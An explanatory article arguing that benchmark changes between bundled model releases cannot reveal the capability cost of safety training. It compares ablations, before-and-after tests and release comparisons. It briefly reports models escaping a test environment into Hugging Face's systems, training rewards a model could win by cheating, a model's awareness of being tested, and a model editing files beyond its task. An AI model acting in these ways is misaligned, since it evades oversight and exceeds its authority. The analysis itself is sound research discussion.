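# Why bundled model releases prevent attributing benchmark changes to safety training

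## What an alignment tax is and what a near-zero claim asserts

An alignment tax is the capability that an AI model loses because of safety training, compared with the same model trained without it. People mostly use the term for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and behind agents that write code or operate a computer. Developers release new versions every few months, and these are often both better behaved and more capable than the old ones. Many people conclude from this that safety training reduces capability little or not at all, but whether that follows depends on which two models they are comparing.

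Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This stage uses most of the data and computing power. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with methods that train it to give answers people prefer. The best known of these methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

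Safety training is any training step meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, be honest, stay within its authority or defer to human oversight. Most of it happens during post-training, often in the same run that teaches the model to be useful. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations, of which about 150,000 were safety examples and the rest covered science, ordinary chat and instruction-following.

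Developers measure the result with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of graduate-level science questions. Developers also publish a system card with a major release, which reports how the model was tested, usually for safety as well as capability.

### The tax as a difference between two models

Write $S(M)$ for the score of a model $M$ on some test. The alignment tax on that test is

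$$T = S(M_{\text{without}}) - S(M_{\text{with}})$$

Here $M_{\text{with}}$ is the model that the developer trained, and $M_{\text{without}}$ is the counterfactual model that the same training would have produced with only the safety training left out. If the counterfactual model would score 80 and the real one scores 77, the tax is three points. A negative $T$ means that safety training raised the score, a possibility that *The case for a negative alignment tax* defends.

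The tax is always on a particular ability. A model could lose nothing on science questions but a good deal on long programming jobs, so a single figure for the alignment tax is an average over whichever tests someone chose. $M_{\text{without}}$, which the definition requires, usually does not exist. A developer has little commercial reason to pay for a second full training run, and the closest substitute it is likely to have is a helpful-only model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones.

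Researchers therefore often work with a formula that needs only models they have. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the tax as the score before safety training minus the score after it:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = S(M_{\text{before}}) - S(M_{\text{after}})$$

Here $M_{\text{before}}$ is the pretrained model, $M_{\text{after}}$ is the same model after one or more stages of post-training, and $S$ is the score on a suite of general tests.

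The two definitions agree when nothing but safety training happened between "before" and "after". Otherwise they differ by exactly what the other training contributed. Let $G$ be the gain that the rest of post-training would have brought on its own, $G = S(M_{\text{without}}) - S(M_{\text{before}})$. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = T - G$$

Suppose a pretrained model scores 60, ordinary post-training alone would raise its score to 70, and post-training with safety examples in the mixture raises it to 66. The alignment tax is four points, but the before-and-after formula gives 60 − 66 = −6, which makes alignment appear to have improved the model. Sun and colleagues largely avoid this problem in their experiments because they start from two open models that had already been through general post-training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They therefore measure how much additional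 safety training lowers performance, on top of whatever safety training the models' developers had already included.

They also offer a reason to expect a tax in the first place. A training step moves the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, a small distance $\eta$ against the gradient of the safety loss, $g_{\text{safe}}$; the gradient is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Let $g_{\text{ref}}$ be the corresponding gradient for some general skill, say coding. To a first approximation the step changes the coding loss by

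$$-\eta \, \langle g_{\text{ref}}, g_{\text{safe}} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is positive when two directions roughly agree and negative when they oppose each other. If they oppose each other, the coding loss goes up and the model gets worse at coding. If they agree, it gets better. At right angles nothing happens, to this order of approximation, and the method that Sun and colleagues propose works by removing the part of each safety update that is not at right angles to a sample of general skills. They do not claim that interference of this kind explains every loss. Poorly chosen data and badly calibrated refusals can also contribute, and so can the sensitivity of the benchmarks themselves. But the expression does show that theory alone fixes neither the size of the tax nor its sign. Somebody has to measure it.

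### Costs that no benchmark shows

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the phrase to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano saw a tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply competent. The tax was whatever he would lose by insisting on the first kind.

Language-model researchers soon took up the term. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) studied simple ways of making a model helpful, honest and harmless, such as prompting. It made an early near-zero claim, reporting that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes". A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, defined the tax as an additional cost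 for aligning the model and presented RLHF as a low-tax technique.

"Additional cost" is a broad phrase. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* entry counts developer time and extra compute as well as lost performance, and marks out two extremes: "No Tax", where aligning the system loses no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one, and "Max Tax", where aligning it loses all performance. Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, separated the costs in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*:

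- Performance taxes are regressions caused by alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline.
- Development taxes are the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researcher time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% of what GPT-3, the model underneath it, had cost to develop.
- Time-to-deployment taxes are the days or months between having a pretrained model and having a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 that took about nine months; with the code and data already in place, Leike thought three would do for a later model.

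Leike also proposed expressing performance taxes in money, by measuring how much extra computing the aligned model needs at the time of use to recover the lost points. If the model always has to produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. (Leike puts the tax for four answers on a tenth of all tasks at 40%, but by the same rule it should be 30%, since one of the four answers was needed anyway.) The advantage of this measure over benchmark points is that a buyer can compare it with a price. It assumes that more computing can recover the loss, which may not be true if the aligned model declines to do the task at all.

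Near-zero claims cover only performance, and safety measures can take a lot of a developer's time and compute without lowering any test score. OpenAI provided an example in August 2026. During tests of offensive hacking skills, some of its models had escaped their test environment and got into the systems of the code-hosting firm Hugging Face. Separately, early evidence suggested that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI classes as critical. The company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and review the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era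 of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute used to run the models.

The 20% overhead applies to the monitored workloads, not to OpenAI's total compute, and the company added that the share varies substantially between workloads. It is still a serious expense, but it would not change benchmark scores because the monitors don't change the model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that OpenAI does not intend to bill customers for it.

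### Three claims that sound alike

Even setting aside the other costs, the claim that "the alignment tax is close to zero" can rest on different comparisons. It can mean that an ablation, an experiment that removes or changes one ingredient and holds the rest fixed, found no loss large enough to matter. It can mean that a model scored about the same before and after a round of post-training. Or it can mean only that a new release scores no worse than the old one.

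In a recent ablation, Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in the pretraining data shapes how a model behaves. They compared models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in such text. The baseline was trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of ordinary web text, then on 50 billion of higher quality. Another model was trained on the same data plus about 1% synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. Each model then faced scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The baseline chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained on the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On scenarios that the synthetic documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%.

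Tice and colleagues report a "minimal safety tax" of at most four percentage points in average performance across seven common benchmarks. Because they had a comparison model, this figure measures the effect of the safety training itself. Such comparisons are expensive, since each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for a model far smaller than frontier models. Other ablations from autumn 2026, including *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) and *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), report gains on some general tasks.

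For a before-and-after claim, consider OpenAI's work on the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a model should put the instructions of the system's operator above those of a user when they conflict. OpenAI took GPT-5 Mini, trained it further on a dataset built to teach this, and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R. It published these scores under the heading "No capability regressions":

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
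|---|---|---|
| IH-Challenge (overrefusal) | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| TensorTrust (overrefusal) | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Chat win rate against o1, an older model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The science and mathematics results support the heading. The last two rows do not clearly support it, since the retrained model won fewer chat comparisons and its preference score fell by six points. A preference between two chat answers is arguably a matter of taste more than ability, so whether the tax is zero depends on which rows count as capability. A customer who buys a chatbot may well care most about the rows that fell. The comparison is still well designed. OpenAI added a single training step, so the before-and-after difference is close to the counterfactual difference, which would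 not be the case if the same calculation covered a whole post-training pipeline.

Claims about releases are the most common kind and the weakest. In the abstract of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic reports "several state-of-the-art capabilities" and, in the next sentence, a "broadly well-aligned model". In its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says the model is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, is comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research and development, and has no new concerning alignment properties. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) similarly names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main baseline.

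None of these statements gives an alignment tax. They report capability and alignment, and a reader who concludes that alignment training did not reduce capability is making his own inference, for which the developers are not to blame. A system card has to help people judge whether a model is fit to release, and comparing the model with its immediate predecessor is sensible for that purpose. The same comparison is a poor way to measure the tax, because the predecessor also had safety training and differed in many other ways.

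### The argument in premises

The case against reading a tax off release scores has four premises.

1. Bundling. A new release differs from the last one in data, scale and training objectives as well as in safety training, so the change in score mixes the effects of all of them.
2. Saturation. On many standard tests the best models score so close together, usually near the ceiling, that a small loss would vanish in the statistical noise.
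3. Elicitation. Testers draw out a model's ability with prompts, tools, reasoning effort and repeated attempts. They change these between versions, and the changes can move scores even when the model stays the same.
4. Coverage. Standard suites lean towards short questions with checkable answers. If a model has learned to keep within its authority, or to stop and ask, the cost should appear mainly on long tasks where it acts on its own, and those get little room.

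Therefore, when a release scores no worse than its predecessor, the size of its alignment tax remains unknown.

If the bundling premise is true, it alone is enough to make the comparison between releases fail, because even a perfect test would measure the combined effect of all the changes between them. The remaining premises matter because some of them also apply to better comparisons. An ablation avoids bundling by design, and a careful experimenter can deal with elicitation by running both models through the same harness, the software that gives a model its tools and records what it does. Saturation and coverage are harder to avoid. The seven benchmarks that Tice and colleagues used cannot reveal a loss on a kind of task that none of them contains.

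The premises about measurement have support in the literature. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety and concluded that saturation, sensitivity to the wording of prompts and leakage of test questions into training data all limit what we can conclude from a score. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. A claim that two scores are "the same" means little without one or the other. Ulurmak and Kurban add that saturation does not make a benchmark invalid, but it does make a small difference in scores weaker evidence of a real difference in ability. This matters for a near-zero tax because it is a claim about such small differences.

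Release scores leave the size of the alignment tax unknown, because they are compatible with a tax of five points, no tax, or safety training that improved the scores. It is therefore a mistake to cite this argument as evidence that developers are hiding a large tax, or to cite the scores as evidence that there is none. The argument doesn't apply to other kinds of evidence, so a good ablation that finds a small tax should be judged on its own merits.

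### Why a developer needs the figure

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to train its agents to defer to human oversight, which means accepting correction, stopping when told to and asking before they exceed their authority. Its competitors may not bother. Ouyang and colleagues put the worry in one line: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Leike spells out the mechanism. If rival companies start from roughly equal pretrained models, and one of them gives up performance on something its customers care about, those customers have a reason to leave, and switching from one company's model to another's costs them very little. He thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he notes that the products differed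 in other ways as well. (This is the bundling problem again, in a different market.)

A wrong figure does harm in either direction. A developer that overestimates the tax will skip a protection that would have barely reduced performance. One that trusts a false zero will train for deference, discover the performance loss when a less scrupulous rival's agent finishes more jobs, and then have to decide quickly whether to undo the training. It also can't count on the rest of the industry to do the same. Anthropic had earlier agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Constantin reported that when OpenAI paused some of its own training that August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

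The pressure is weaker where the model has no market to compete in. Leike gives the example of a company that uses its own AI systems to do alignment research. If that work would cost 1% of the next model's development budget before any tax, a tax of 1,000% would bring it to only 11%, and he thought a performance tax of ten or even a hundred times could be acceptable there. An agent sold to do office work or write software could not absorb a tax that large, and a few points either way could determine whether its developer keeps the training for deference.

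## Why one release cannot be split into its causes

A developer that wants to know those few points will look first at the numbers it already has, the scores of its last model and its new one. Suppose the old model scored 70 on some test and the new one scores 78. The rise is the sum of everything that changed in between:

$$\Delta S = d + n + c + a + e + I$$

Here $d$ is the effect of new training data, $n$ of scale (more parameters, or more computing power used for training), $c$ of new capability objectives such as extra reinforcement learning on coding problems, $a$ of safety training, and $e$ of different testing conditions. The last term, $I$, is the effect of interactions between these changes, which can't be assigned to any one of them. If safety training lowers the benchmark score, $a$ is negative.

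The two scores give only the left-hand side, 8, while the right-hand side has six unknowns. For any value of $a$, some choice of the other five makes the sum equal 8. The invented histories below all add up to 8. For simplicity, the old model in each history had no safety training, so $a$ is the alignment tax with its sign reversed.

| History | Old score | All other changes | Safety training | New score |
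|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap safety training | 70 | +9 | −1 | 78 |
| Expensive safety training | 70 | +14 | −6 | 78 |
| Beneficial safety training | 70 | +6 | +2 | 78 |

Suppose safety training lowers a model's benchmark score by six points while the release's other changes raise it by fourteen. The developer would report an eight-point gain, the same result as if safety training had lowered the score by one point and the other changes had raised it by nine.

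Real releases are harder still, because the old model had safety training too. Write $T_{\text{old}}$ and $T_{\text{new}}$ for the taxes on the two versions, and $R$ for the rise that would have happened if neither had any safety training. Then, under fixed testing conditions,

$$\Delta S = R - (T_{\text{new}} - T_{\text{old}})$$

So even someone who knew $R$ exactly would learn only how much the tax had changed. If the tax is five points in both versions, it cancels out, and comparing the releases doesn't reveal it.

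In September 2026, for example, Anthropic moved from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1. The score on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, rose from 169.9 to 174.6, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese press report. The safety results were mixed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, reports less misaligned behaviour overall than in Mythos 5, but somewhat more frequent undesirable answers to single harmful requests than in recent Claude models. The published figures are consistent with the model gaining 4.7 points partly because its training made it more permissive, but also with it becoming better behaved without losing any capability.

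### Effects that do not add

Interactions make it unclear what "the cost of safety training" refers to in the first place. Take another invented case, with only two changes, a bigger model and added safety training, and suppose that all four combinations exist:

| | Without safety training | With safety training | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Large model | 75 | 74 | 1 |

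The score rises 14 points, from 60 for the small model without safety training to 74 for the large model with it. Adding safety training before scaling up lowers the score by four points, from 60 to 56, while adding it afterwards lowers the score by one point, from 75 to 74. The interaction is the difference between these two effects, 74 − 75 − 56 + 60 = 3 points. By definition, the alignment tax is one point for the large model and four for the small one, so a developer that measured it on the small model and applied it to the large one would overestimate it by three points.

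In Sun and colleagues' theoretical expression, the damage a safety update does to coding depends on how two gradients align, and both gradients depend on the model's current parameters. The same batch of safety examples can therefore do more harm in one model than in another, or more at the end of training than in the middle. The proportion of safety examples in the training mixture may also matter. In Tice and colleagues' fine-tuning data, about 7% of the conversations were safety examples. If a developer doubled the rest of the data, that share would fall by almost half even though the safety data stayed the same.

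Direct evidence from frontier models is limited. Askell and colleagues reported in 2021 that larger models show no significant alignment tax, which implies that the tax depends on model size. More recently, Anthropic put four models through the same batch of post-training and audited them for misaligned behaviour. 机器之心 reports scores of 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Stronger pretrained models behaved better after the training. These scores measure the benefit of safety training, so they are only indirect evidence about its effect on benchmark performance. Anthropic treats them as preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested. Still, if the benefit of the same training varies this much with the underlying model, it would be odd to assume that any loss in benchmark performance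 stays constant.

### How many training runs it would take

Experimenters in other fields separate mixed causes by deliberately varying each one. Four factors (data, scale, capability objectives and safety training) that can each be old or new give 2⁴ = 16 combinations. In a full factorial design, experimenters train one model for each combination and use the 16 scores to calculate every separate effect and interaction. Comparing old and new testing conditions requires no extra training, because testers can run the same model under both.

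Someone willing to assume that there are no interactions can write

$$S = \beta_0 + \beta_d x_d + \beta_n x_n + \beta_c x_c + \beta_a x_a$$

where each $x$ is 0 for the old version of a factor and 1 for the new one. This has five unknowns, so it takes at least five runs. Five leave nothing over for checking the assumption or for estimating how much scores vary between runs of the same recipe. A release and its predecessor supply two of the sixteen combinations, the one where everything is old and the one where everything is new.

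Sixteen is also a low count because it treats "capability objectives" as a single factor. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks a model learns from. Testing ten separate changes would require 1,024 combinations.

A developer that wants to measure only the alignment tax needs far fewer than sixteen runs. It needs only the counterfactual model, with enough repeats to rule out chance, because that model's score already reflects every interaction at the new model's size and mixture. The real obstacle is that developers have no commercial reason to pay for even one extra run at full scale.

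The cost of the extra run depends on when the safety training happens. If it all happens in post-training, the developer can keep the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages. This doesn't work if pretraining also includes safety measures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment improvements that run from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning, so removing all of them would mean training the model again from the beginning.

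Factorial experiments are practical on small models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, crossed model recipes with public data sets, both from 2019 to 2025. They trained the combinations at several sizes, using at most 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest size, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement hardly interacted, and a purely additive formula explained 88% of the variance in scores.

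That is the best evidence here for ignoring interactions, and it deserves some weight, but neither factor was safety training. The other 12% is also not negligible. It contains noise as well as interactions, and corresponds to a typical error of about 35% of the spread in scores (the square root of 0.12). If the scores in such a grid had a standard deviation of five points, the additive formula would typically miss by 1.7 points, which is as large as many of the taxes in dispute. Patel and Han also doubt that their data result carries over to large models, which have enough spare capacity to absorb poor text. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American AI laws, is ten million times the size of their largest run.

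### What system cards disclose

The developer's own documents may not be enough for an outsider to work out what changed without running experiments. In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages, roughly 476,000 words in all, and found that two releases can each come with extensive tables but little evidence for a clean, direct comparison between them.

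Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its section on training data and process fits on one. The training data were a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private data sets, and synthetic text from other models, which Anthropic deduplicated and filtered. The card describes post-training as "rigorous" and aimed at an assistant that follows the values in Claude's constitution, the company's document on how the model should behave. The section doesn't give quantities, the order of the training stages, or a comparison with how Anthropic trained Fable 5. A later part of the card reviews faults in the training environments, such as rewards that the model could win by cheating, but this doesn't help separate the causes of a benchmark change.

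OpenAI's equivalent section on GPT-6 Astra is two short paragraphs, one on data and one on reasoning. It opens with "Like OpenAI's other models", as do the corresponding sections of the GPT-5 card and the GPT-5.6 preview card. Elsewhere, the Astra card gives more information about safety training than Anthropic's introduction does. It mentions new techniques against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), training against an automated attacker, stricter behaviour towards users OpenAI has flagged as high-risk, and protections for teenagers in post-training. The card shows that many parts of the safety training changed at once, but not how much of each there was or how each affected any capability score.

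OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), produced under European law, puts the text data at "more than 10 trillion tokens", the top band on the form, which has no upper limit. Two successive models could both fall in that band even if one was trained on five times as much text as the other. The only large public data set that OpenAI names is Common Crawl, an archive of the web. The summary lists safety among the possible uses of synthetic data but gives no amounts, and it will also cover all later releases in Astra's lifecycle. It partly confirms the bundling premise, because OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model. Comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, the main baseline in the system card, therefore means comparing two separately built systems.

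Developers have an obvious reason for saying so little, since the details could help their competitors. The evaluation organisation METR had unusual access to study how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could help other developers. A full account of what changed between two Claude models would presumably be at least as useful to a competitor.

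Open releases, by contrast, let other people train the missing comparison model. Patel and Han could build their grid because others had published both the recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and data sets such as OpenWebText and UltraFineWeb. This documentation doesn't by itself show how much safety training lowered benchmark scores, because even a complete list of changes doesn't give the effect of each one.

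### Whether a rising score limits the tax

A higher score in a new release shows that the safety tax was smaller than the gains from the other changes, but not that the tax was small. In the earlier example, the model rose from 70 to 78, and the old version had no safety training. The tax is then $T = R - 8$, where $R$ is the number of points the other changes would have added on their own. Putting an upper limit on the tax therefore requires an upper limit on $R$.

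The scoring scale sets a crude limit on the tax. No model can score above 100, so the counterfactual model would have gained at most 30 points, and the tax is at most 22. Common sense suggests a tighter limit, because a 20-point tax would mean that the other changes added 28 points in a single release, which a reader who knows the field may find incredible. Release scores can therefore count against a very large tax, but they can't distinguish between small ones. Anyone who accepts that new data and more reinforcement learning could add 9 points can't dismiss a gain of 14 as impossible, even though a gain of 9 implies a tax of one point and a gain of 14 implies a tax of six.

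### Trend lines and pretraining loss

A developer's past scores might give a better limit on $R$. If its models have improved at a steady rate, one can extend that trend to the date of the new release, treat the result as the missing model's score, and count any shortfall as the tax.

The earlier models used to fit the trend line also had safety training. If that training lowered every model's score by five points, including the new one's, the line would be five points too low, the new model would land on it, and the estimated loss would be zero. A comparison with the trend can therefore detect a sudden change in the loss from safety training, but not a loss that stays constant.

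The trends have also steepened sharply in recent years. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its public Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Another Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024. For Anthropic's models, the estimated acceleration depends heavily on when it is assumed to have started. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model Mythos Preview, growth on the company's internal index went from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the acceleration started with Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it started with Opus 4.6. At the faster rates, the index would rise by 4.8 or 11.2 points over the next two months. If the next model then gained five points, an analyst using the first estimate would report no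 loss from safety training, while one using the second would report a loss of six points.

The trend reply requires a measurement of the new model itself, taken before the safety training. In late 2026 two developers published something close to that. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, and *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) followed in response with Anthropic's. Pretraining loss measures how badly a raw pretrained model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. The two chief scientists were discussing whether loss could serve as a speed limit for the industry. Kaplan notes two properties that matter for the tax. Loss does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, where a model learns to solve problems and also to be honest and harmless, and researchers can use it to forecast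 how strong a model will be.

Predicting the final score from the loss and counting the shortfall as the tax fails on the developers' own data. The figures below come from 机器之心. The scores are on Anthropic's internal index, and the losses are comparable only within one company because each company measures loss on its own text.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
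| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A straight line through GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 predicts a score of about 128 for o3. Its actual score was 149, which gives an alignment tax of minus 21 points. Safety training is unlikely to have improved o3 that much. Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

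The opposite error is also possible. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Capability scores have not sped up as much. An analyst who used pre-2026 data to predict scores from loss could therefore expect too much of the newer models and mistake the shortfall for a tax. The relationship between loss and score also varies at Anthropic. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002, and from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, it rose 4.8 points while the loss fell by 0.011.

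Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Measuring the alignment tax requires knowing how much higher the model would have scored without safety training, which a lower bound cannot show. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, also point out that it is unclear what a worse loss means when a developer changes its training objective, data or tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens).

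Loss does, however, help separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training. The three Claude Sonnet models have the same loss to three decimal places, so better pretraining probably explains little of the 10.5-point rise between them. Most of the rise would then come from later training or from how Anthropic ran the tests. This roughly rules out data and scale as causes, but it doesn't separate capability training from safety training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's graph as showing that its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. On that reading, the gains that could have hidden a drop in scores caused by safety training arose mainly in the same stage as most of the safety training.

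### Pooling releases and comparing developers

One release gives only one equation, which is too few to separate the effects of data, scale, capability training and safety training. A regression on the score changes from dozens of releases could estimate the average effect of each, given good records of how much each one changed every time. The system cards show that outsiders do not have those records.

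Suppose that developers opened their books. The ingredients would still tend to grow together. If every release adds $x$ units of capability training and $kx$ units of safety training, and these have effects $\beta_c$ and $\beta_a$ per unit, then

$$\Delta S = \beta_c x + \beta_a k x = (\beta_c + k\beta_a)\,x$$

and the data determine only the sum in brackets, however many releases one collects. In reality the proportions vary somewhat, which gives the regression something to work with, but the less they vary the wider the error bars become.

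Developers also don't choose their safety training at random. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra because the model had reached the company's critical level of hacking ability. If more capable models generally get more safety training, safety training will tend to correlate with high scores, and a regression will underestimate how much it lowers them or even suggest that it raises them. It is also unclear which training should count as safety training. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) tried, for a different purpose, to separate work that improves capabilities from work that does not, and concluded that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. For example, training a model to follow its instructions more exactly could reasonably be classified either way.

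Comparing developers is more promising in theory. If one company overhauls its safety training and another leaves its own unchanged, subtracting the second company's benchmark gain from the first's removes any gain shared across the industry. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, assumes that both companies would have improved by the same amount if neither had changed its safety training.

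*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread by a pseudonymous writer, separates the capability trend by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed around the middle or end of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both speed-ups and reached Anthropic a year later. With Epoch AI's slopes of 14 and 6 points a year, a company that adopts reasoning training a year late falls eight points behind. Someone who compared the two companies over that year, and knew that the slower one took safety training seriously, could have reported this difference in timing as an eight-point alignment tax.

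It is also hard to find another company that left its safety training unchanged to use as a comparison. A much stronger comparison would be between models from a single developer that share a pretrained base and a training schedule and differ only in their safety examples. That would be a controlled experiment, which does not require a second company.

### When the net result is enough

A buyer has little need to know what caused a change in scores. If the new model scores 78 on the work she needs done, the old one scores 70 and the price is the same, she should take the new one, whether safety training lowered its score by one point or six. An official judging how dangerous the released model is also has to assess only the finished product, which release scores describe as well as the tests allow. But a developer deciding whether to train its next model to defer to human oversight needs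 to know the effect of that training alone, because it can change that one ingredient and keep the rest. The rise from 70 to 78 doesn't show how many points the developer would regain by leaving that training out.

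## Which model the safety-trained model should be compared with

Developers rarely train an otherwise identical model without the safety training, so people compare the released model with an existing one. There are five candidates, and the gap in scores means something different for each.

| Compared with | How it differs from the released model | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| The previous release | Data, scale, objectives and safety training | Net progress between versions |
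| The pretrained base model | No post-training | Helpfulness and safety training together |
| A helpful-only model | No training to refuse harmful requests | The cost of that training, but not of training for honesty or deference |
| A copy whose refusals someone removed afterwards | Fewer refusals, plus any damage from removing them | The cost of refusing and holding back |
| The same weights with relaxed safeguards | Weaker filters and classifiers around the model | The cost of the safeguards |

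### The previous release

A fall in score from one release to the next is as hard to interpret as a rise, and could be mistaken for an alignment tax. For example, FrontierCode is a set of 150 programming tasks taken from real open-source projects. On its main subset, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% at its best setting, 2.6 points below Fable 5.

Anthropic looked into the gap and found that Fable 5.1 lost points by doing more than it was asked to do. FrontierCode fails any solution that changes a file outside the scope of the task, even if the change is correct. At high effort, Fable 5.1 sometimes added small edits that nobody had requested, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. Its success on the correctness criteria kept rising with effort. Safety training is meant to discourage going beyond the request, so more of it might have raised the score.

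### The pretrained base model

The base model has the same pretraining data and scale as the finished model, so comparing the two removes much of the bundling. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4's base model with the model after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training had not substantially changed the model's capability.

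That conclusion covers post-training as a whole. OpenAI's training rewarded GPT-4 for useful answers, and on a separate set of prompts it also rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests. With $G$ again standing for the gain from the rest of post-training, here the helpfulness training, the tax is

$$T = G - 0.3$$

If helpfulness training alone would have added four points to the average, safety training lowered the average by 3.7 points. If helpfulness training alone would have added nothing, safety training raised the average by 0.3 points.

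There is a decent argument that $G$ and $T$ were both small. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so if testers show it a few solved questions, it will answer the next one in the same way. Training it to follow instructions adds little to its score on such a test. If $G$ is close to zero, $T$ is too, and the exam averages are fair evidence that GPT-4 lost little of its exam knowledge.

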